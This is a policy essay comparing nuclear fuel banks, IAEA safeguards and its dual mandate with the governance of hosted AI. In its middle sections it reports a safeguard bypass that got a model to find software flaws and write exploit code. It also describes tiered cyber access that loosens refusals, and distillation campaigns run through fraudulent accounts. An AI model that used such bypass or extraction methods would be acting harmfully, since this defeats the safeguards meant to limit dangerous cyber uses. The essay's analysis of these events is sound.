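A fuel bank is meant to cover that risk. Russia has kept 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in reserve at Angarsk since 2010. If the IAEA asks for some on behalf of a member state without nuclear weapons, Russia delivers it and the state pays the market price. The United States diluted 17.4 tonnes of surplus weapons uranium for its own reserve, sold some of the resulting low-enriched uranium to pay for the work, and kept about 230 tonnes. The US Energy Department decides who may buy it.

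Only the third reserve belongs to an international body, and it comes closest to the fuel pool that Eisenhower proposed in 1953. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million for it, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on the condition that governments add $100 million. In December 2010 the IAEA's Board authorized the agency to set up the bank as a supplier of last resort. The bank opened in August 2017 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2019) records the delivery of 32 cylinders from the French company Orano in October 2019 and 28 from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, in December. Russia had enriched the uranium in the second shipment, so the bank got its stock from the same few suppliers whose failure it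 insures against.

Donors pledged $150 million, which the IAEA expected to cover the bank's costs until 2036. The donors included the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and the use of its national guard to protect the site, according to Power Technology.

A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all of its nuclear material, and be complying with it. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking. It does not have to give up enrichment, now or later.

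The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of enriched uranium. The IAEA says this is enough to run one large reactor, which could power a big city for three years. The World Nuclear Association says such a reactor needs 24.3 tonnes a year. Fuel stays in the reactor for about three years, so a full load is about 73 tonnes, which the bank could supply with a little left over.

| Reserve | Stock | Years of fuel for one large reactor | Who decides on a release |
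|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | 3.7 | The IAEA's director general, under rules set by its Board |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes | 4.9 | The IAEA's director general asks; Russia delivers |
| American reserve | About 230 tonnes | 9.5 | The US Energy Department |

Together the three reserves could run 18 large reactors for a year, and the world has more than 400. The figures are slightly too high, because some of the Russian uranium is less enriched than most reactors need. The IAEA bank stores uranium hexafluoride, so a state that drew on it would still need a factory to turn it into fuel rods of the right design, and few countries have one.

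No state is publicly known to have drawn on the IAEA bank. The market may be working, with the bank as cheap insurance, or the bank may cover an event that hardly ever happens. The history of actual cut-offs supports the second explanation.

### Why buyers distrusted the promise

In the early 1970s the United States was almost the only country selling enrichment to the non-communist world. By mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had promised the whole capacity of its plants, and it stopped signing new contracts. Some foreign customers who thought they had contracts found that these had become conditional. This persuaded other countries that they should not depend on a single supplier, even though nobody intended it as a punishment. It strengthened the case for Eurodif and Urenco, and contributed to Brazil's decision to sign the 1975 deal with West Germany, which included both enrichment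 and reprocessing plants.

India's dispute with the United States over reactor fuel was political. An American company had built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and under a 1963 agreement the United States was to supply their enriched fuel for thirty years. In return, India promised to use only American fuel in them. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Following a grace period of about two years, the act barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused these safeguards and considered the 1963 agreement binding. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against two further fuel shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate upheld his decision 48 to 46. The two governments ended the dispute in 1982 by letting France take over the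 supply. China and then Russia later supplied the same reactors.

Congress thought India had broken the spirit of the bargain and the United States was right to stop supplying it, while India thought a supplier had changed the terms of a contract after the reactors were built. Both descriptions are accurate. Other buyers could see that a thirty-year promise had lasted less than twenty years.

Iran's complaint concerns Eurodif. In the mid-1970s the shah's government acquired Sweden's former 10% share through a joint company with France, and lent France $1 billion toward the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers canceled most of the nuclear program, stopped paying and asked for the loan back. When they later wanted the uranium, France would not deliver it. The two governments settled the financial claims in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian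 officials have since cited this as proof that a share in a foreign plant is worthless, though they tend to leave out that Iran abandoned the contract first.

Many developing countries without such a grievance also disliked the proposals of 2003 and 2004. They read Article IV of the NPT as giving every member the right to enrich, and saw fuel guarantees as a way to divide the world into permanent producers and permanent customers. When the IAEA's Board voted on the Russian reserve in 2009, eight members opposed it, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. A year later the Board approved the IAEA's own fuel bank with no votes against and six abstentions. By then the bank's supporters had made clear that using it would not affect any country's right to enrich. They won acceptance for it by dropping the original aim of getting countries to give up enrichment in return for guaranteed fuel.

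The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and it now runs four South Korean-built reactors on imported fuel. It also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbor a better deal, so US negotiations with Saudi Arabia matter to the UAE.

The bank would have done little about any of the three disputes. It is far too small to have met the shortage of 1974. India has never had comprehensive safeguards, so it would not have qualified. Iran had no working power reactor to fuel in the 1980s. The bank protects a country that keeps all its safeguards commitments and is cut off for an unrelated reason, and even critics of the suppliers have trouble naming such a country. The conditions are narrow so that suppliers can still use the threat of a cutoff to discourage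 weapons programs. Taiwan gave up its program in the 1970s partly because the United States could have stopped its fuel, and a bank that supplied everyone would have removed that pressure.

### Access without the weights

Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, named the AI version of this idea in *Structured Access* (2022). Until about 2020, the debate over dangerous AI research was mostly about whether to publish it. Shevlane pointed to a third option, hosted access, which OpenAI had adopted for its GPT-3 model. The developer must then restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reconstructing it. Shevlane thought a cloud service was much better suited to both tasks than software on the customer's own machine.

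At first, developers usually offered every customer the same service. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began sorting customers by level of trust, mainly for cybersecurity work.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few partner organizations. In April it added tiers, the highest of which came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained further for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving about 40 organizations access to its strongest model. The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels:

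- **Daybreak Blue** reduces refusals for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking repairs. Individuals can apply if they are adults, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The reduced refusals do not extend to OpenAI's most capable general model, Astra.
- **Daybreak Red** adds authorized attacks, such as writing a program that exploits a flaw or trying to break into a client's network. Only organizations can apply. The most advanced specialized model requires yet another approval.

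OpenAI decides on each application, weighing the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could do for security in general. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Customers may not resell their access or pass it on, much as a country with a 123 agreement may not pass on American nuclear technology without permission.

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organizations it had chosen. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced on April 7 that companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would use the model to find flaws in their software. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries were to join in June. They included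 suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program open to applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that it did so because the models on general sale now block most cyber work, including much that defenders need. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the program's three tiers. The lowest takes applications from security teams protecting their own systems, small security firms, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The middle tier is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks. The highest is for a small group allowed to test systems such as power grids,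 aircraft controls and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

Safeguards differ greatly between access tiers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 try ten simulated cyber operations five times each. For a customer without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With the lowest tier's safeguards, four attempts succeeded. With the middle tier's, nothing was blocked and 34 succeeded. So the supplier limits dangerous uses mainly by deciding which applicants to approve and for which tier, whereas with uranium it can limit the enrichment level.

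A state that requests fuel from the IAEA's fuel bank knows the conditions in advance and belongs to the agency that applies them. A foreign hospital or power company that applies to one of these programs depends on an American company's judgment and, at Anthropic's highest level, on the American government's as well. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work on this scale, but none has taken it over. Foreign customers soon learned how much the American government's judgment could matter.

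### The suspension of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. They were the same model with different safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws it was supposed to leave alone and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

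At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive ordered it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The directive cited national security but gave no details. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

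The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also said that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow bypass would have to halt nearly all new releases. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 security specialists from companies including Adobe and Nvidia asked the government to reverse the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting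 flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks."

Foreign partners could not tell whether they still had access. The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing members, including the American security firm Dragos, kept using it. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had been invited to join, learned that it could no longer get access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

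On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls entirely after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

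Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Most of what is known about the episode comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger. The government has not published its evidence. The Next Web mentions unconfirmed reports that officials feared a China-linked group would exploit the bypass.

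### Compared with a fuel cut-off

A reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, so its owner has months to find another supplier. Congress also gave India about two years' notice of its new conditions. Anthropic's customers had no notice, and a company that had built the model into its products lost access to it on a Friday evening.

However, they could replace it far more easily. Most could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model the same day and accept somewhat worse results, whereas India needed a new agreement with France before Tarapur had a secure fuel supply again. The June suspension was therefore an inconvenience for an ordinary customer, but it may have been much worse for a team in the middle of repairing a power company's software.

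Foreign buyers may care most about the reason supply stops. The United States stopped supplying India after India tested a bomb and rejected safeguards, but Anthropic's foreign customers had done nothing to cause their cutoff. The fault was in the product, so good conduct could not have protected them. It is fair to ask, as Accascina does, why other governments should not have the same assurance as the American one, even though the order applied to foreign nationals and Anthropic extended it to everybody.

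A reserve like the one in Kazakhstan would be hard to set up for AI, because a stored copy of a model's weights, unlike stored reactor fuel, would give whoever held it the full capability. An international body could perhaps run the model for customers who had been cut off, without handing them the weights. But the United States would first have to let the weights go abroad, and trust the body to keep them secure and judge customers well.

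Relying on a hosted model also exposes the customer's data to the supplier, which buying reactor fuel does not. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A customer abroad who asks the model to check a system for flaws is sending an American company a description of that system. An American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within hours. Few other governments would want a model on American servers to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. Anthropic plans to let some companies store the data in cloud systems they control, which should ease this worry but not the fear of being cut off.

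### What a customer can learn from the service

Customers don't learn to build centrifuges by burning reactor fuel. The spent fuel contains plutonium, but the supplier can take it back, as Russia does from Bushehr. An AI customer keeps the model's answers and, with enough of them, can train a rival model. This technique, called distillation, is a way around Shevlane's second requirement.

A rival can imitate a stronger model's skills without seeing its weights. It sends the model a large number of requests, chosen to cover the skills it wants, and collects the answers, including any reasoning or working code in them. Then it trains its own model to produce similar answers to similar requests. This works because each answer is a worked example of the skill. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to turn a small open model into a passable chatbot for less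 than $600.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers who spread the requests over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. The same month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still finding ways around its restrictions.

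These accusations come from competitors, and outsiders can't check the logs. The accusations also don't show how much the three companies gained. Another model's answers are of little use to a developer without a good model of its own and the chips to train it, and 150,000 exchanges can't account for the strength of DeepSeek's model. Still, the episode shows that refusing to sell to a country does not stop its companies from buying. The trusted programs have tighter identity checks and forbid resale, which should make distillation harder for the most dangerous skills. For ordinary skills, the developer faces an awkward choice because fuller and clearer answers help imitators as well as honest customers.

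Customers who don't want to train models also keep some of the benefits of hosted access. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners used the Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. Once partners repair a flaw, it stays repaired even if Anthropic stops serving them. In this respect, hosted access provides a more lasting benefit than fuel. O'Keefe worries that a country might take its benefits and leave, but that worry applies less to repaired software than to almost anything else on his list.

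### Models that nobody can switch off

When a supplier refused to sell fuel, a country with reactors had to find another supplier, build its own fuel plant or go without. India's Tarapur reactors used fuel from four suppliers in turn, and each could have stopped selling. AI customers can instead download an open-weight model and keep it, an option fuel buyers never had.

How good an alternative open-weight models are depends on how far they trail the best hosted models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they trailed by an average of about three months on its index of general capability. The delay may be longer for the cyber skills that worry governments most. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release theirs without safeguards. It also found that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the simple flaws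 in Amazon's report, but this is weak evidence of a short delay because nearly any recent model could find those flaws.

A government worried about being cut off could therefore keep its own reserve of a recent open-weight model and enough chips to run it. Unlike the uranium in Kazakhstan, the model would not be used up. It would slowly go out of date, and the government would depend on foreign developers, many of them Chinese, to keep publishing better ones. But a hospital system or a tax office could keep using a year-old model.

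Customers can rely on a foreign AI service more comfortably when they have a fallback. But the fallback also gives the supplier less leverage, because losing access would set customers back a few months instead of leaving them without electricity. A promise of hosted access is therefore unlikely to persuade a country to accept intrusive inspections or give up something it badly wants.

American export rules add a further difficulty. Reddie points out that they were written for goods and information that cross a border, whereas a hosted model stays in the United States while people abroad use it. In June the government nevertheless treated that use as an export. Open-weight models have so far avoided such controls because nobody can contain them after publication. The restriction therefore applied to a model whose developer screened requests, kept records and could close accounts, but not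 to models whose developers can do none of these things. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that an open-weight model is more dependable, even though it has fewer safeguards.

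## Can one body promote a technology and police it?

The US Commerce Department, which cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, also promotes American AI abroad. An agency that both promotes and polices an industry may go easy on it. The IAEA has promoted and policed nuclear technology since 1957, and the US Atomic Energy Commission did both domestically until Congress split it up in 1974.

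### Aid that comes with inspectors

The IAEA's Statute gives the agency two aims. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". The second aim covers only assistance that the agency provides, requests or supervises. The duty to check all the nuclear material in a country came later, with the NPT.

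The Statute combines promotion and policing in its procedure for giving aid. A government that wants help with a nuclear project applies to the agency's Board of Governors. If the Board approves, the government signs an agreement that rules out military use and accepts safeguards on the project. Inspectors may then visit the relevant sites at any time, see the records and question the staff. If they find a violation and the government doesn't correct it, the Board can stop the aid and ask for the equipment back. It must also report the violation to the UN Security Council.

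The Statute lets the agency prevent stockpiling by requiring a country to deposit with it any plutonium from an aided project that the country's reactors and research don't need. This would have addressed much of Albert Wohlstetter's later complaint, but governments never put it into practice.

Many developing countries disliked inspection from the start. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha objected that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help, while countries with their own programs escaped them. The main defense of the double mandate is that an agency offering these governments only inspectors would have had little to attract them. This fits Röhrlich's finding that governments adopted the controls they could agree on. Atoms for Peace was also, she adds, an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to turn public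 attention away from its military side, so promotion helped the suppliers as well as the inspectors.

The agency has sometimes used its aid as leverage. In November 2006 the Board declined to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, and the following March, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, the Board cut or restricted 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects. Iran went on enriching uranium, because the aid was too small for its loss to matter much to a government that badly wanted enrichment.

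### Where the money goes

The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular operating budget for 2026 at €436.1 million. Nearly all of it comes from compulsory dues, which members pay on a scale based on the United Nations' own. The agency expects another €129.1 million, mostly from voluntary contributions, for technical cooperation, its program of aid to members.

| Work | Regular operating budget, € million | Technical cooperation program, € million |
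|---|---|---|
| Verification (safeguards) | 171.4 (39%) | 0 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 (11%) | 19.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for health, food, water and the environment | 48.5 (11%) | 75.0 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 (10%) | 34.1 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 (7%) | 0 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 (22%) | 0.7 |
| Total | 436.1 | 129.1 |

Safeguards get more of the agency's compulsory funding than all its promotional work combined. With the aid program included, promotional work gets about €222 million, which is more than safeguards get, not counting further donations the agency hopes to raise for both.

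Recipients of aid resent having to rely on voluntary payments. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, told the agency's budget committee in May that aid still lacked "sufficient, assured and predictable resources". The target for voluntary payments into the main aid fund in 2027 is €98 million, but no member has to pay its share. The group wants the budget to treat promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important.

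At the same meeting, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) also supported aid, but it stressed that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material grows. Neither side got an increase, because members froze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. The agency treats the freeze as a cut of 3.8% a year after inflation.

Compulsory dues have not protected the inspectors' funding either. According to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), the United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments soon, the agency could not meet its legal obligations. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that members still owed €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total. Under the Statute, a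 member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of dues, so a large contributor can leave the agency badly short of money before facing any penalty.

Some critics think the double mandate weakens inspection. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the agency's conflicting goals sometimes slow its adoption of new safeguards tools, and that nobody has settled whether aid, safeguards or safety comes first. The budget dispute makes this plausible, because governments that want more aid have a reason to resist spending more on inspectors. But an agency that only inspected would still depend on the same governments that pay late, and it would have less support from developing countries.

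### Did the agency's aid help countries seek the bomb?

A more serious charge is that the agency's promotional side made more work for its inspectors. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. Earlier studies had counted deals between governments but left out these projects, although they are the most widely available form of nuclear aid. Brown and Kaplow expected some of the projects to make a weapons program cheaper, and so more likely. They found that countries that had received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that the effect was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

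The result has the same weaknesses as Fuhrmann's work on bilateral agreements. There are few weapons programs to study, and some governments may have sought the aid because they already wanted a bomb. Hymans, in *Security Studies*, disputes the underlying assumption that more help makes a country better able to build weapons. He argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to do so.

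Brown and Kaplow's finding also concerns only aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, and most of the agency's aid now goes to other things. In 2026 it plans to spend €35.2 million of its technical cooperation money on human health, including cancer treatment, and €3.1 million, or 2.4% of the program, on the fuel cycle and nuclear waste. If Brown and Kaplow are right, the agency could remove most of the danger by being careful with this small part of its aid, without having to stop promoting nuclear technology.

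### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for encouraging a private nuclear industry, licensing its reactors and protecting the public from them. These duties conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety experts reported that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway, and at first refused to release the committee's report. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

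The dispute that harmed the AEC most was about emergency cooling. If a main pipe breaks in a large reactor, emergency water has to reach the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water escaped through the simulated break instead. The test equipment did not closely resemble a real reactor, but the results cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge reactors safe. The AEC issued interim rules and kept licensing reactors. At public hearings that opened in January 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they too had doubts. Safety researchers also complained that the division that funded their work was more interested in a new type of reactor it was also developing.

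Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had failed to apply a new environmental law properly when it licensed reactors. In 1973 the AEC released papers from a study it had left unpublished since 1965. The study had found that the worst possible reactor accident could do much more damage than the AEC had estimated in its published 1957 report.

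Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy research agency took over reactor development and weapons. Distrust of the AEC was one reason for the split. Another was that, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the government wanted a single agency to develop every source of energy.

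The split soon made a difference. While the research agency was trying to keep secret the facts about reactor-grade plutonium, Gilinsky, at the NRC, was warning the public about plutonium. In 1980 the NRC voted against the fuel shipments to India. An agency also responsible for the success of American reactors would have found it harder to do either.

But separation didn't fully solve the problem. President Carter used his authority to overrule the vote on India. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

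The AEC's two jobs conflicted more directly than the IAEA's do. The AEC promoted and regulated the same reactors, so extra safety requirements delayed plants it wanted built. The IAEA promotes cancer clinics, for example, and its inspections rarely delay them. A bomb made with the IAEA's help would also badly damage its promotional work, so its promoters have some reason to want good inspectors.

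### AI offices with two jobs

AI testing is closer to the AEC's situation, because a regulator that finds a dangerous capability in a new model may have to delay a product that its government hopes to sell.

At the US Commerce Department, trade officials promote exports of American chips and models, while the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips may leave the country. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, is part of the department's standards agency. All three answer to the commerce secretary. When the department gave the center its present name in June 2025, it also told the center to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

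That September the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but a foreign buyer has reason to be wary of a safety finding that the seller's government also uses to promote sales.

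The June 2026 suspension shows that the department can act harshly against a leading American company. But the evidence is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much security or commercial concerns influenced the order or its withdrawal. An independent regulator could also have made a mistake about Fable 5, but fewer people would have suspected it of protecting sales.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a milder version of the problem. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment and has signed cooperation agreements with several of the companies whose models the institute tests. The institute has nevertheless published unwelcome findings, including how quickly users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. It can't license or ban a model, so it has less power to abuse than the AEC had. But it relies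 on developers to grant early access voluntarily, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

Developers have the most direct conflict of interest, since they sell the models they assess. Anthropic's account of its September models is unusually detailed and includes failures, but Anthropic chose the tests and paid the outside testers. Regroup Playbook reports that some leading developers have begun giving independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. That should make it harder to hide a bad result, though it doesn't settle who checks the evaluators.

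In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body that would move some of this testing out of the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that he modeled it on FINRA, the organization that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States.

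The article compares industry funding with the practice of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA deals with this by giving public members a majority on its board, but public members can have conflicts of interest too. The article therefore recommends separating three tasks, with separate funding from the outset:

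- writing the specifications for what counts as safe, with no money from AI companies
- building shared testing tools, which the companies could pay for
- evaluating the models.

This goes further than Congress did in 1974. It also deals with a problem the AEC didn't have, which is that most people able to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. According to the article, allied governments will probably be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards, which is one reason for wanting an international body.

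### Would a double mandate work for AI?

Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, draw lessons for AI from the IAEA's dual mandate, citing Fuhrmann, as well as Brown and Kaplow, on the risks of nuclear aid. The evidence in those two studies suggests that an AI agency should be selective about what it promotes. Help with using AI in hospitals or farming resembles the IAEA's health projects. Helping to train large models or sharing the weights of powerful ones is closer to fuel-cycle aid.

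Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, see benefits as a way to bring countries into an agreement. They point out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, like the IAEA, has both roles, supporting peaceful chemistry and inspecting chemical plants. They also consider strong inspection powers essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons while belonging to it.

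This bargain would be hard to carry over to AI. The IAEA's aid went mainly to countries that had promised not to build a bomb, and these were also the countries its inspectors most needed to watch. The states that already had nuclear weapons supplied the technology and were largely exempt from inspection. With AI, the laboratories that most need inspecting are in the United States and China, which don't need an agency's help to get good models. Offering benefits would mostly win the consent of countries with little to inspect. Their consent could still be useful, especially from countries that host large data centers, but it would not get inspectors into the leading laboratories. Belfield's proposed agency, which would also have a double mandate, would face the same problem with China.

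### The proposals of 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a joint declaration on AI. Regroup Playbook counts more than 30 supporting countries and describes a call to keep AI under human control, build on existing UN bodies and explore whether a new institution is needed. But an opinion piece by a former OECD official in IPS Journal counts Finland, Norway and more than 20 others, and describes a much firmer plan for mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. In both accounts, the declaration emphasizes control. The agency in the second account would police AI by setting standards and coordinating a response when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

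The open letter published on October 13 by about 400 scientists from 34 countries is also about policing. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber skills and to keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually be public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. Developers would at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, a month after six American companies signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. The article mentions no promotional role for the body.

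The United Nations has two new AI bodies, neither of which is a regulator. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assembles evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a place to discuss it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) would give the dialogue something closer to the IAEA's double mandate. Governments would negotiate a single framework that included common evaluation of frontier models and linked the rules to fairer access to AI. Of these proposals, this one most clearly combines control with sharing.

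A body that only policed AI would avoid the AEC's conflict of interest, but it would have less to offer the many countries that want access to AI more than they want to restrain it. Governments could create one institution to evaluate models and another to share AI's benefits, and require countries to join the first to get help from the second. That would keep the IAEA's exchange of help for oversight without asking the same officials to both promote and judge models.

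Any such body would also need protection from its most powerful members. The IPS Journal article suggests borrowing a rule from the OECD's anti-bribery convention. Members approve technical assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so no country can block a finding alone. The rule would not stop members from withholding their dues. The United States and China would probably owe an AI agency the most and also have the most for it to inspect, and unpaid dues at the IAEA show how easily a large contributor can weaken an inspectorate without openly opposing it.

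## Can diversion be detected in time?

Even an independent, well-funded inspectorate can detect diversion too late. The agreements that NPT members sign with the IAEA give it the task of detecting diversion in time and deterring governments through the risk of early detection. To make this workable, the agency had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors should notice the loss.

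### Quantities and deadlines

A nuclear plant keeps an account of its nuclear material. About once a year, the operator measures everything on hand, and inspectors check the result. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as opening stock plus additions, minus removals, minus closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If it finds only 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

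Inspectors also make their own measurements. They weigh containers, count the neutrons and gamma rays that material gives off, and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a blue glow, which helps inspectors tell it from dummy fuel. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened what inspectors have already measured. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, inspectors have to measure again.

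The IAEA watches for the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a government would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the bomb's other parts and the necessary workshops are ready. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the corresponding detection deadlines.

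| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

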